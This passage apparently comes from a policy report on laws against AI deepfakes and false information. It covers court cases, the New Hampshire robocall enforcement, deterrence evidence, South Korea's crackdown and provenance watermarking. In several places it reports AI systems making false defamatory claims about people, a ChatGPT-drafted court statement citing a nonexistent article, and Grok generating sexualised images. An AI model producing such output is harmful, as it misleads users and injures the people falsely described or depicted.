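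The Montana order, like the one in California, covers only the plaintiffs. The judge cited *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court restricted orders that protect people who are not parties to a case. The statute therefore still applies to a Montana cartoonist who has not sued. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that the ruling lets Bartel and his committee use AI-generated advertisements in this year's election.

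**Minnesota** still has its law, but courts have not decided whether it is constitutional. Kohls sued there too, with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. US courts hear a challenge only from someone with *standing*, which here means someone who faces a credible threat of enforcement. The trial judge found that Kohls lacked standing because he had labelled his videos as parody, which put them outside the statute. Franson had standing because she had reposted an unlabelled copy of the Harris video, but she had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction.

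The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, upheld both findings in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) quotes Chief Judge Steven Colloton, who wrote that her delay undercut the "sense of urgency" that such a request normally involves. The court refused a rehearing, and the case is now on hold for possible coordination with X's separate suit, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). Minnesota's attorney general wants the judge to dismiss X's suit for lack of standing as well.

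Minnesota's lawyers had argued, with the support of two experts, that free debate could not counteract deepfakes. One expert, the Stanford professor Jeff Hancock, had used ChatGPT to help draft his statement, which cited a journal article that did not exist. The judge excluded the statement. The exclusion has little bearing on whether Hancock's conclusion was right, but it left the state with less evidence on the point that had mattered most in California.

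Kohls fell outside Minnesota's law because his videos carried a voluntary label, whereas California's label requirement was one reason its statute failed in court. A law that treats a label as one way to avoid liability is easier to defend than one that dictates the label's wording and size. In August 2026, the Babylon Bee challenged another compulsory law, suing New Mexico over required disclosures on AI-generated satire, according to The New York Sun's *Babylon Bee Sues New Mexico Over Law Requiring Disclosures on AI-Generated Satire*.

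None of these cases measures how much speech the laws suppress. Mendez mentioned a "real risk" that malicious lawsuits could chill protected speech, but American law did not require him to count how many people had stopped speaking. The plaintiffs are also unusual, because they have lawyers and an audience and gain publicity by suing. People who quietly delete a joke don't appear in the judgments. A court can therefore strike down a law that hardly anyone had noticed, or leave in place one that silences thousands.

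### False-information laws in other countries

Courts outside the United States have also struck down offences of spreading falsehoods, often because the wording was too loose. In 2010 South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down a telecommunications offence of spreading false messages with intent to harm the public interest. The case arose after prosecutors charged an economics blogger known as Minerva. The court held that "public interest" was too vague to tell people what they could not say. South Korea's ban on campaign deepfakes defines the medium, purpose and dates much more specifically, although its seven-year maximum sentence would still raise questions of proportionality.

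In the 1990s, Ugandan prosecutors charged two journalists with publishing false news likely to cause public alarm. Their story had repeated a claim that Congo's president had paid Uganda in gold. The Supreme Court struck down the offence in 2004, holding that the constitution protects false statements too and that speculative danger did not justify such a broad restriction. Courts struck down more recent laws on false information in Mongolia in November 2025 and in Uganda in March 2026.

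By contrast, Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2021 upheld the power to order corrections under the country's online falsehoods law, POFMA. Singapore's constitution lets parliament impose restrictions on speech that it "considers necessary or expedient" for certain purposes, including public order. That wording gives judges much less room to review a restriction than Mendez had.

Since 2018, a French judge has been able to order a stop to the spread of false claims in the three months before a national vote, and must decide within 48 hours. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, upheld this power that December but limited it. Both the falsity of the claim and the risk to the vote must be obvious, and opinions, parodies, exaggerations and partial inaccuracies are exempt. The spread must also be deliberate, massive, and artificial or automated. These limits would protect nearly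 every individual speaker, but they also make the law weak against a single convincing fake that people share of their own accord.

### Duties to remove

AB 2655, the other California law, required platforms with at least a million users in the state to provide a way to report deceptive election content and to remove such content if it appeared within 120 days before an election. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that Mendez granted judgment against the law on 5 August 2025.

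The court based its decision on Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that bars treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post and overrides conflicting state laws. The court therefore did not have to decide how much protection a deepfake deserves.

California argues on appeal that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers. According to *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), filed in support of the challengers, the state reasons that publishers choose what to host and the law gives platforms no choice. The state also compares the law with rules against distributing child sexual abuse material offline. The Washington Stand, a conservative outlet, reported that the state's lawyer stressed that the law applies only to large platforms, and that the governor's office still considers labelling rules for deepfakes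 "commonsense".

FIRE and TechFreedom reply that deciding whether to exclude a post is what publishers do, so the state cannot avoid Section 230 by taking that decision away from them. This seems to be the right reading of the statute. They also argue that California has shown no evidence of an existing problem and that the law would catch true speech. The last objection has some merit, since a cloned voice reading a candidate's real words is not an authentic recording, even though the message is accurate.

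Most countries have no close equivalent to Section 230, so their courts have had to weigh removal duties against free expression directly. In 2020 France's Constitutional Council struck down a requirement that platforms remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Platforms would have had to judge legality quickly, without a court, and would have faced heavy fines if they were wrong. The Council concluded that this would encourage them to remove lawful posts too, a problem known as collateral censorship.

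The main issue in India's case was who decides what is false. A 2023 rule let the central government set up a fact-check unit to identify "fake, false or misleading" content about its own business. Platforms that kept such content online risked losing their legal immunity. The comedian Kunal Kamra and several press associations challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court.

The government argued that it was best placed to know the facts about its own work, that the rule did not apply to opinion or satire, and that platforms could keep a post up with a disclaimer. The two judges disagreed on whether to accept these arguments, and in September 2024 a third judge broke the tie against the rule. He found that its terms were vague and that it would likely have a chilling effect on platforms, and he held that the constitution does not allow the state to restrict speech simply because it is untrue.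 The rule also gave the government an advantage over private citizens, who had no similar unit to check claims about them.

The European Court of Human Rights is more willing to accept duties on companies. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), it allowed the Estonian courts to hold a news site liable for hateful reader comments that had stayed up for about six weeks. But the following year it ruled against Hungary for holding websites liable for comments that were merely rude. The difference suggests that a removal duty is most likely to be upheld when the content is unlawful on its face, which false information often isn't.

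### Duties on AI providers

Minnesota's ban on nude-image tools is the leading test of a duty to filter. xAI, Grok's maker, sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It argues that the ban is overbroad and requires no intent to harm. According to Gizmodo, the company says the ban could cover shirtless men, people in swimwear and satire, and gave the example of a picture of two American governors as sumo wrestlers. TechSpot reports that, by xAI's calculation, a company whose users made 100,000 images covered by the ban could owe $50 billion.

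The state replies that xAI has brought the hardest kind of case to win. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a company that challenges a whole law before anyone has enforced it must show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh its constitutional ones. In its response to xAI's first motion, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued that the company effectively concedes that many applications are lawful. Its later statement, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), cites an estimate that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The legislature passed the ban by 197 votes to one.

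On 31 July Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI's request to block the law immediately, because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it. He refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September for much the same reason, and said the balance of harms tipped "steeply" towards the state. He did not assess whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

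The Eighth Circuit reversed the practical outcome on 2 October by blocking the ban during xAI's appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the one-sentence order gave no reasons. The judges may have thought the First Amendment argument strong, or only wanted to pause enforcement until they decide. The litigation has so far produced almost no law on filters.

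No court appears to have ruled yet on a duty to watermark AI output or attach provenance metadata. The nearest American case concerns a California law that requires AI companies to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it compels speech and threatens the company's trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused an injunction because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (Brittain, 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*). xAI appealed, and the state told the Ninth Circuit that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

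A hidden marking should be easier to defend than that, because "An AI system made this file" is a short statement of fact that reveals no trade secret and doesn't interrupt the picture. A provider would probably argue that the *Zauderer* rule covers only advertising, or that the image is its customer's political speech and the state may not attach anything to it. The rule's reach is unsettled. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit heard argument on whether climate reporting laws compel only "purely factual, uncontroversial" commercial statements, according to King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California’s SB 253 and SB 261*.

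Visible labels are more vulnerable to free speech challenges. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, is challenging California's mental health warnings on social media because they would make platforms "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. An AI label is more neutral than a health warning, but requiring providers to put one on every political cartoon would invite the objection that succeeded in *Kohls v. Bonta*. California's AI Transparency Act reduces this risk by requiring providers only to offer a visible label, which users can choose whether to apply.

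| American law | Whom it binds | Latest ruling | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | People who post election fakes | Blocked for the plaintiffs, August 2025 | Free speech, vagueness |
| Hawaii Act 191 | People who post election fakes | Struck down, January 2026 | Free speech |
| Montana SB 25 | People who post election fakes | Blocked for the plaintiffs, September 2026 | Free speech |
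| Minnesota s. 609.771 | People who post election fakes | Injunction refused, February 2026 | Standing and delay |
| California AB 2655 | Platforms | Struck down, August 2025; on appeal | Section 230 |
| Minnesota nude-image ban | Providers | Blocked during appeal, October 2026 | None given |
| California training-data law | Providers | Injunction refused, March 2026; on appeal | Challenger unlikely to win |

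### When the model makes the false statement

If a chatbot generates a false accusation, the person it accuses can try suing the provider for defamation. Section 230 may not protect the provider, because it covers content from somebody else. During a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not cover AI-generated text, but the Court has not decided the question.

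American plaintiffs have struggled for other reasons. In 2023 a journalist using ChatGPT received a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company. She held that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the output as fact, given the warnings he had seen and his quick discovery that it was wrong. She also found that Walters had not proved OpenAI was at fault and that he had suffered no loss, since the journalist never published the claim.

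The reasoning about warnings may not apply to other products. A search engine's AI summary appears above the results whether or not the user asked for one, and people have less reason to doubt it. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 after an AI Overview wrongly reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says it lost customers as a result, which would be the kind of harm that Walters could not show. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over false claims by its chatbot, but Meta settled in August 2025, so the case produced no ruling.

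German courts have been quicker to hold the provider responsible. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI after Grok, the chatbot that the challengers' expert in California had offered as a fact-checker, falsely claimed that taxpayers fund the campaign group Campact. The Munich court's interim ruling of May 2026, which Google is appealing, went further in its reasoning, treating AI Overviews as Google's own statements. A search engine that only lists other people's pages normally has to act once it knows about an unlawful one, but under the Munich court's reasoning Google can't wait for a complaint about an AI Overview before acting.

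Part of the difference between the countries comes from what plaintiffs seek. German law lets people obtain an order to stop a false statement without proving that the company was careless, whereas an American plaintiff who wants damages must prove fault. Such an order also restricts free expression less than damages do, because it concerns one statement that a court has examined. But if the provider can't reliably prevent the same error from returning in different words, the order gives it a reason to refuse questions about named people.

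Both approaches depend on a victim who notices the statement and goes to court. A chatbot that gives the wrong polling hours defames nobody, and a voter who stays home because of the error would struggle to prove a loss that a court could compensate.

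## Enforcement records and studies of whether punishing users deters

When a chatbot misleads a voter by mistake, there is nobody to prosecute. In January 2024, however, voters in New Hampshire received a fake phone message from President Biden, and a political consultant had written the message and ordered the calls. State prosecutors, a federal regulator and a voters' group each took action against him, and the regulator and the voters' group also pursued phone companies. Few cases allow such a direct comparison of different responses to one AI-made falsehood.

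### The New Hampshire robocalls

New Hampshire held its presidential primary on Tuesday 23 January 2024. Biden was not on the ballot because of a dispute between the state and the national Democratic Party over the date, so his supporters were asking voters to write in his name. On the Saturday before the vote, the consultant, Steve Kramer, sent a script to a street magician in New Orleans, who received $150 for using the voice-cloning service ElevenLabs to turn it into a recording that sounded like Biden. The recording told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in the primary does not stop anyone from voting in November.

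According to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, Kramer hired a firm called Voice Broadcasting to make the calls and told it which number to display. He picked the mobile number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party who was helping to lead the write-in campaign, because people are more likely to answer a local number. By 7:12 on Sunday evening the firm had placed 9,581 calls. The number's owner had to leave dinner to deal with calls from confused strangers, and reported the message to the state attorney general's office the next morning.

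Kramer was wrong when he told the magician that nobody could trace a call with a false number. An industry group that traces robocalls identified the carrier, Lingo Telecom, which named Life Corporation as its customer. Life's reply to a subpoena, dated 7 February, led investigators to its sister company, Voice Broadcasting, and to Kramer. Kramer kept quiet until 26 February, three days after the magician had told NBC News about the job.

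Prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 of impersonating a candidate, each carrying up to one year. Several counties had brought charges, and the courts merged them into one trial (NHPR, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). Kramer admitted ordering the calls and testified that he wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never named Biden and Biden had not declared himself a candidate there. In June 2025 the jury acquitted him on all 22 counts (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025).

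Juries don't give reasons, but the defence relied on the wording of laws written with other conduct in mind, not on the use of AI. A deepfake offence like Minnesota's, which covers realistic fakes of any person, would have removed the argument about whether Biden was a candidate, but not the one about whether the primary counted as an election.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, which was $1,000 for each of 3,000 verified calls, doubled because of the seriousness of the conduct. It applied a 2009 law against displaying a false caller number with intent to defraud or cause harm. The FCC used the cloned voice as evidence of Kramer's intent, but it could not have imposed this fine for the same recording if he had displayed his own number.

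Lingo's mistake also concerned the caller's number. American carriers attach a digital signature to each call that indicates how sure they are that the caller may use the number shown. Lingo gave Kramer's calls the highest rating without checking, which made other carriers less likely to spot them. In May 2024 the FCC (2024) proposed a $2 million fine. Lingo settled in August for $1 million and agreed, in a consent decree with the FCC (2024), to follow a compliance plan and check its customers more thoroughly. Provenance metadata does roughly the same job for pictures. Both depend on the signing company to get the record right, and an incorrect record can do more harm than having none.

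The League of Women Voters, a civic group, and three voters sued Kramer, Lingo and the two calling firms in March 2024. Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting accepted a judgment acknowledging that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters", according to the League of Women Voters. Kramer never appeared in court. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled against him by default on all four claims and banned him from running such campaigns nationwide, the League of Women Voters announced. The judge also ordered him to pay each voter $7,500. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the voters or the FCC, and that he had ignored the lawsuit because a jury had already acquitted him, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A criminal acquittal does not settle a civil claim, which requires less proof.

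| Action | Against | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State criminal trial | Kramer | Voter suppression, impersonating a candidate | Acquitted, June 2025 |
| FCC fine | Kramer | False caller number | $6 million, September 2024; he refuses to pay |
| FCC penalty | Lingo | Failure to verify the caller number | $1 million and a compliance plan, August 2024 |
| Civil lawsuit | Kramer | Voting rights, robocall and state election laws | $22,500 and a nationwide ban, November 2025; he refuses to pay |
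| Civil lawsuit | Lingo and the two calling firms | The same | Settled, 2025 |

The companies settled, while the man who planned the calls avoided conviction and refuses to pay his fine. The difference probably has less to do with the law than with what each party had to lose. A carrier needs the FCC's permission to stay in business, and the FCC had warned that other carriers could refuse all of Lingo's traffic. A consultant can ignore a fine and keep working for years. None of the three proceedings targeted ElevenLabs, whose software made the voice.

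Action against the companies also came too late to help the voters. The calls lasted about an hour, and the FCC did not order Lingo to stop until 6 February, two weeks after the primary. The FCC says similar action during active campaigns cut robocalls about car warranties by 99%, and robocalls about student loans by 88% in one month. These are the regulator's own figures, and they include no comparison with scam calls it left alone. They also concern campaigns that went on long enough to be blocked, unlike a single burst of calls on a Sunday evening.

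### Who gets caught

In June 2026 police arrested Jonathan Rinaldi, who lost a 2025 race for New York City Council as a Republican. He is charged with third-degree forgery and possession of forged instruments and could face up to two years in prison. Prosecutors accuse him of posting an endorsement sheet with the real logo of the Queens Jewish Alliance, which had not endorsed him, and a fake *New York Post* article in which a Democratic council member endorsed him. An AI-made photo showed the two men shaking hands. According to ABC News' *New York City Council candidate is accused of forgery over AI-generated posts* (2026), Rinaldi would neither confirm nor deny making the posts and called the arrest an attack on free speech.

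The forgery law is older than generative AI, so prosecutors do not have to prove that Rinaldi used AI, but they do have to prove that he intended to defraud, deceive or injure someone. New York defines a "written instrument" broadly enough to include online writing that could help or harm a person. A fake endorsement sheet easily fits that definition, but it is less clear that the AI-made videos Rinaldi allegedly posted do, which appeared to show support from a police precinct and an elementary school. New York might therefore need a special deepfake offence less than a state with a narrower forgery law does, at least for fakes that contain text.

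The complaint quotes instructions that Rinaldi allegedly typed into an AI tool, including "face swap the man on the left". Such records, whether from a suspect's device or from the AI company, can prove both that a picture is fake and that the person meant it to be. Screenshots of an AI chat served the same purpose in the Pandan Reservoir case. So a provider that keeps logs can make user offences easier to enforce, even if its pictures carry no marking.

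The arrest came about seven months after the election. A 2024 New York law requires disclosure of deepfakes in campaign material and lets targeted candidates ask a court to stop them, which could happen before polling day.

Police in Delhi acted much faster. On 3 October 2026 a video began to circulate that looked like security camera footage of a man in police uniform mistreating a woman at a protest. Three days later police announced they had arrested the man who ran the channel, according to Webindia123's *Delhi* (2026). They say he admitted making the video with AI to turn protesters against the police, and that he described himself as an independent journalist. This account of the interrogation comes from the police, who had an interest in the matter because three women who identified themselves as journalists had complained that officers harassed them at the same protests.

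Sexual deepfakes of real people have led to more prosecutions than political deepfakes, though even these prosecutions have been slow to begin. In May 2025, President Trump signed a federal ban on publishing sexual deepfakes, and in April 2026 a defendant in Ohio became the first to plead guilty to publishing AI-generated images, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* (2026).

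Kramer left a trail of emails, payments and subpoenas, Rinaldi allegedly promoted his own campaign, and the man in Delhi ran the channel. Police have a much harder time with anonymous accounts on foreign services. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) identifies anonymity, access to platforms' data and national borders as obstacles in British investigations of sexual images made with Grok. South Korean police have sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign messaging services and platforms, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026). Enforcement records are therefore a poor sample of the people who make fakes, because they mostly cover those who were easy to find.

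### What the official totals count

In February 2026, China's internet regulator announced that it had acted against 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content, according to the technology news site TechNode. The violations included invented stories, impersonation of public figures and fake incidents. Some of the content was deceptive, but some may have been harmless posts that lacked a label, and the totals don't separate the two. The number of accounts may also exceed the number of people penalized, since one person can run many accounts, and losing an account is a much lighter penalty than detention.

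The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online monitor of AI incidents that uses AI to summarise news reports. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* gives a larger figure for a similar campaign. OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* lists 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps, but these include violent material and content that endangers children. The three totals may overlap, so adding them could count some cases twice.

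China's criminal statistics are even broader. Abbas and colleagues report that prosecutors charged 323,000 people in 2023 with crimes that involved the internet, but that number covers telecom fraud and online gambling as well as rumours. It is almost no help in estimating how often prosecutors use Article 291a, the offence of spreading false reports of disasters and epidemics.

Singapore's government had counted 92 cases and 146 correction directions under POFMA, its online falsehoods law, as of 1 July 2026, according to Abbas and colleagues. That is a little over one case a month since the law took effect in October 2019. A correction leaves the post online, so most of these cases involved no punishment. The government has used the law repeatedly against a small number of people and organisations. The tally excludes convictions under the separate false-message offence that prosecutors used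 at Pandan.

In one Singaporean case, a threat of prosecution seems to have failed to deter. In 2024 the man who had claimed on TikTok that the government could trace votes received two-year conditional warnings over his videos from 2023. In August 2025 he posted another video that allegedly broke the law, and prosecutors then charged him over both the old videos and the new one, according to the Singapore Police Force. The case did not involve AI, and one man's behaviour proves little about anybody else's, but few people would have had a clearer warning of the consequences.

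In October 2025 a UK member of parliament asked the government to assess how effectively the authorities enforced the law on malicious messages. The minister gave conviction numbers but did not assess how effective enforcement was. Parallel Parliament's *Malicious Communications Act 1988* (2025) lists 14 convictions for false communications in 2024, the offence's first year, and 294 for threatening ones.

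The minister's figures are hard to reconcile with others. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group, cites data that prosecutors released to *The Telegraph*. In early 2025, those data showed 292 people charged with the new communications offences, 23 of them for false communications, and 67 convictions. The minister's figures add up to 308 convictions in 2024 alone. Different dates or counting rules might explain part of the gap, but both conviction counts are best treated as approximate.

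The false-communications offence accounts for a tiny part of British enforcement against online speech. *Britain's Free Speech Problem* (2026), a report by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, used freedom of information requests to count at least 62,199 arrests for three communications offences combined from 2021 to 2025. It also counted 12,292 convictions, or about 2,500 a year. Most were for grossly offensive, indecent or menacing messages, which do not have to be false to be illegal.

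The report's regional figures are more useful for thinking about deterrence. Police in Cumbria made 25.7 arrests per 10,000 residents over the five years, while police in neighbouring Northumbria made 1.9. The same message therefore seems to carry a very different risk of arrest in the two areas. Comparing the amount of illegal speech in each area would show whether arrests deter it only if the arrest rates caused the difference in speech rather than resulted from it. Cumbria might have more arrests because its residents send worse messages or complain to the police more often, or because its officers arrest people whom officers elsewhere would telephone instead.

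### The missing denominator

Becker's model multiplies the penalty by the probability of conviction, which is the number of convictions divided by the number of offences. All these records give only the number of convictions. If people in Britain sent 1,400 criminal falsehoods in 2024, the 14 convictions mean a one in 100 chance of conviction. If they sent 1.4 million, the chance was one in 100,000, which a rational offender could ignore.

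For most crimes, researchers estimate how many offenses go unrecorded by asking a sample of the public whether they have been victims. This could work for sexual deepfakes, because the victim may know about the image. It works badly for false news, because someone who still believes a fake cannot report having been fooled by it.

Enforcement records also include only the people whom the law failed to deter. Someone who gave up the idea of a fake crocodile because a man had been jailed for one does not appear in them. A rise in convictions could therefore mean that the law is failing because more people are breaking it, or that it is starting to work because the police are catching more of them. In China, the totals also depend on how many campaigns the regulator decides to run.

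### What researchers know about deterrence in general

Criminologists have much better evidence on whether punishment deters burglary, robbery and drunk driving than on whether it deters spreading false information. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. He found little reason to think that making long prison sentences even longer prevents crime. In a 2017 review, the economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary similarly found considerable evidence that crime falls when there are more police, and far less that it falls when sentences are harsher.

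On this evidence, South Korea's long maximum sentence for campaign deepfakes and Singapore's extra years for people who use bots or fake accounts probably add little deterrence.

Nagin also distinguished between police presence and police investigation. Officers who stand on a street corner discourage a robber who can see them, and studies of concentrated patrols find that crime falls. The evidence that investigating crimes afterwards deters anyone is weaker. Offences that punish users for false information depend almost entirely on investigation afterwards, because no officer watches as someone types. The nearest equivalent to a patrol may be a platform that reads a file's markings when somebody uploads it and labels it at once. A poster who expects this faces near-certain detection, though the only penalty is a label. If Nagin's distinction holds online, a provider duty could supply some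 of the deterrence that people usually expect from criminal law. That is an inference from street policing and deserves little weight until it is tested.

People also have to know the risk before it can deter them. In 2005, Gary Kleck and colleagues interviewed 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties in the United States about how likely and how severe punishment was where they lived. The answers had essentially no relationship to actual arrest and sentencing figures. If people cannot judge the risk of arrest for robbery, which they often hear about, they are unlikely to know it for an offence with 14 convictions in a year. Kramer, who by his own account had run campaigns in 38 states, believed that nobody could trace his calls.

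This suggests that publicity matters more than the exact number of cases. One well-reported sentence may change what people believe more than a hundred unreported ones. An acquittal in a famous case, such as Kramer's, could therefore weaken deterrence, even though investigators found him within three weeks.

### South Korea's crackdown

The closest thing to a before-and-after test of punishing people for deepfakes comes from South Korea, though it involves sexual images, not false news or campaign deepfakes, which the country also bans. In August 2024 journalists and activists drew attention to chat rooms on the messaging app Telegram where members shared AI-made sexual images of people they knew. The police began a crackdown on 28 August, and a month later parliament extended the law to people who merely possess or watch such images.

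By 25 September the police had received 812 reports that year and caught 387 suspects, of whom 324 were teenagers, according to The Korea Times (2024). By 25 October the totals had risen to 964 reports and 506 suspects. Daily reports fell steeply over the same weeks, which the police attributed to their arrests, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year*.

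The claim looks weaker over a longer period. The table combines daily averages from The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day* and from an October report in The Korea Times (2024). The last row shows the 1,553 deepfake cases that police recorded in the following year, divided by 365. The case count comes from The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025).

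| Period | Cases a day |
|---|---|
| 1 January to 27 August 2024, before the crackdown | 1.85 |
| 28 August to 25 September 2024 | 12.66 |
| 7 to 13 September 2024 | 17.57 |
| 18 to 25 October 2024 | 2.86 |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | About 4.3 |

The steep fall the police mentioned was from a peak that the crackdown had helped create. Even at its lowest, in late October, the daily figure was higher than before the crackdown, and over the next year it averaged more than twice the pre-crackdown level. If arrests deterred people, the effect was too small to bring cases back down to that level.

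It would be just as wrong to conclude that the crackdown failed, because several other things changed at the same time.

Sexual deepfakes were on the news every day in September 2024, which probably led victims who had kept quiet for months to come forward at the same time. Reports would then have risen even if offences had not, and fallen once those older cases had reached the police, even if no one had been deterred.

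A dedicated police task force started work during the same period. Police arrested 267 people from January to August 2024 and 963 in the seven months after the crackdown began, according to Seol's *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes*. Officers who search for offences also find unreported ones, which can enter the statistics too.

The amendments made it a crime merely to watch a sexual deepfake, so the later figures can include conduct that the earlier ones left out.

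Image tools became cheaper and easier to use during these months, so offences might have risen much faster without the crackdown, though there is no way to check this.

Some offenders may have moved from Telegram to services the police could not access. This displacement would look like deterrence in the figures, but the victims would be no better off.

Comparisons of arrest rates may mix two different counts. Abbas and colleagues contrast the 387 suspects of 2024 with about 16 arrests from 793 reported cases over the previous three years. But Korean police count the suspects they catch separately from those they hold in custody, and in October 2024 they had 506 caught and 23 in custody. If the 16 were people in custody, the contrast is far smaller than it appears.

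Between November 2024 and October 2025, the police booked 3,557 suspects for online sex crimes and took 221 into custody, according to The Korea Herald. Deepfakes made up about a third of the cases. For the first seven months of 2026, ThreatCluster's *South Korea Arrests 419 Suspects in Major Deepfake Crime Crackdown* (2026), a summary of a Korean newspaper report, gives 419 deepfake suspects, fewer than half as many as in the first seven months of the crackdown. The drop could mean fewer offences, less police attention or offenders who hide better, and the arrest figures alone can't show which.

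Nearly 62% of the deepfake suspects in the year to October 2025 were teenagers, and 78 of the 506 suspects in 2024 were too young to be criminally punished. The prison term is irrelevant to suspects that young, though the prospect of a police officer contacting their school or parents might deter them. Older offenders have often received sentences far below the maximum, according to an analysis of judgments from 2020 to 2024 cited by Abbas and colleagues. On Nagin's view of deterrence, this leniency should matter less than whether the police find the offender.

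### What a direct test would need

The South Korean figures lack a comparison group. A convincing study would follow the same kind of false content in two similar places, only one of which had introduced a penalty. In 2014 the economists Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang made this kind of comparison for illegal sharing of music and films, another offence that people commit at home on a computer. In April 2009 Sweden made it easier for copyright holders to find out who was behind an internet address, which raised the risk for people who shared files illegally. The economists compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which had not changed their laws. Over the next six months, internet traffic in Sweden fell by 16% relative to its neighbours, and music sales rose. After about six months the effects had almost disappeared, probably because few people had faced any consequences.

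The Swedish result fits the general research closely. People changed their behaviour when they thought they might be identified, and changed back when they learned they probably would not be. A new false-information offence could follow the same pattern, with violations falling after the announcement and returning to normal once people notice how rare convictions are. But most file sharers could buy the music cheaply instead. Someone who wants to discredit a politician with a fake has no legal substitute that works as well, so the initial drop might be smaller.

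File-sharing also leaves a measurable trace in internet traffic, but there is no agreed way to count falsehoods. Fact-checkers' databases include only what fact-checkers had time to examine, and a new law can change how much they examine by frightening sources or attracting funding. Counts of posts that platforms remove are flawed in the same way as arrest figures, because they rise with enforcement effort.

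The evidence Abbas and colleagues present on false-information laws does not meet this standard. They offer the South Korean numbers as a baseline for later research, not as a finding.

An experiment could avoid some of these problems. Researchers could show social media users a set of true and false posts, warn a random half of them that sharing falsehoods is a crime, and compare what each group chooses to share. How informative the results were would depend on the details of the design.

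The experiment would need a third group that gets a reminder about accuracy without any legal threat. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2021) sent more than 5,000 Twitter users a message asking them to judge whether a single headline was accurate, and the quality of the news sources those users shared improved over the following day. A legal warning also makes people think about accuracy, so without the third group the researchers would credit the threat of prison with an effect that a reminder alone can produce.

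Researchers would also have to count true posts as well as false ones. If a warning halved the sharing of both, the law would have made people quieter but no more careful about what is true. An experiment of this kind would measure only ordinary users who share what they come across, not the smaller number of people who make fakes for money or power. Those people would be unlikely to volunteer, and an online warning would tell them nothing about the risk that they had not already considered.

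## Technical tests and field audits of watermarks, labels and filters

The evidence on provider duties is much more direct than the evidence on user offences. Researchers can make an AI picture, post it and check whether anything still identifies it as AI-made, but they can't count the fakes that a prison sentence prevented. Such tests also show where a duty fails between the generator and the reader.

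### Signed records

Many large AI companies attach provenance metadata in the open C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) format. The program that makes a picture writes a short record of what it did, calculates a digital fingerprint of the picture, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can use a free tool to check who signed the record and whether the picture still matches the fingerprint. Editing programs that support the standard add their own signed entry when someone changes the picture.

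Checking an image's metadata almost never gives a false alarm, but the metadata is stored separately from the pixels, so a screenshot doesn't copy it. Google DeepMind researchers point out in *SynthID-Image* (2025) that metadata is often lost by accident and is trivial to remove on purpose.

Like Lingo Telecom's call ratings, the signature is reliable only if the signer is. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its camera-signing service after a photographer found that one model would sign an image it had not taken.

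### Watermarks in pictures and sound

Google's SynthID marks a picture after the image model has finished it. An encoder changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, and a matching decoder looks for the pattern. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any image model. The decoder can abstain when the evidence is unclear, which helps limit false alarms.

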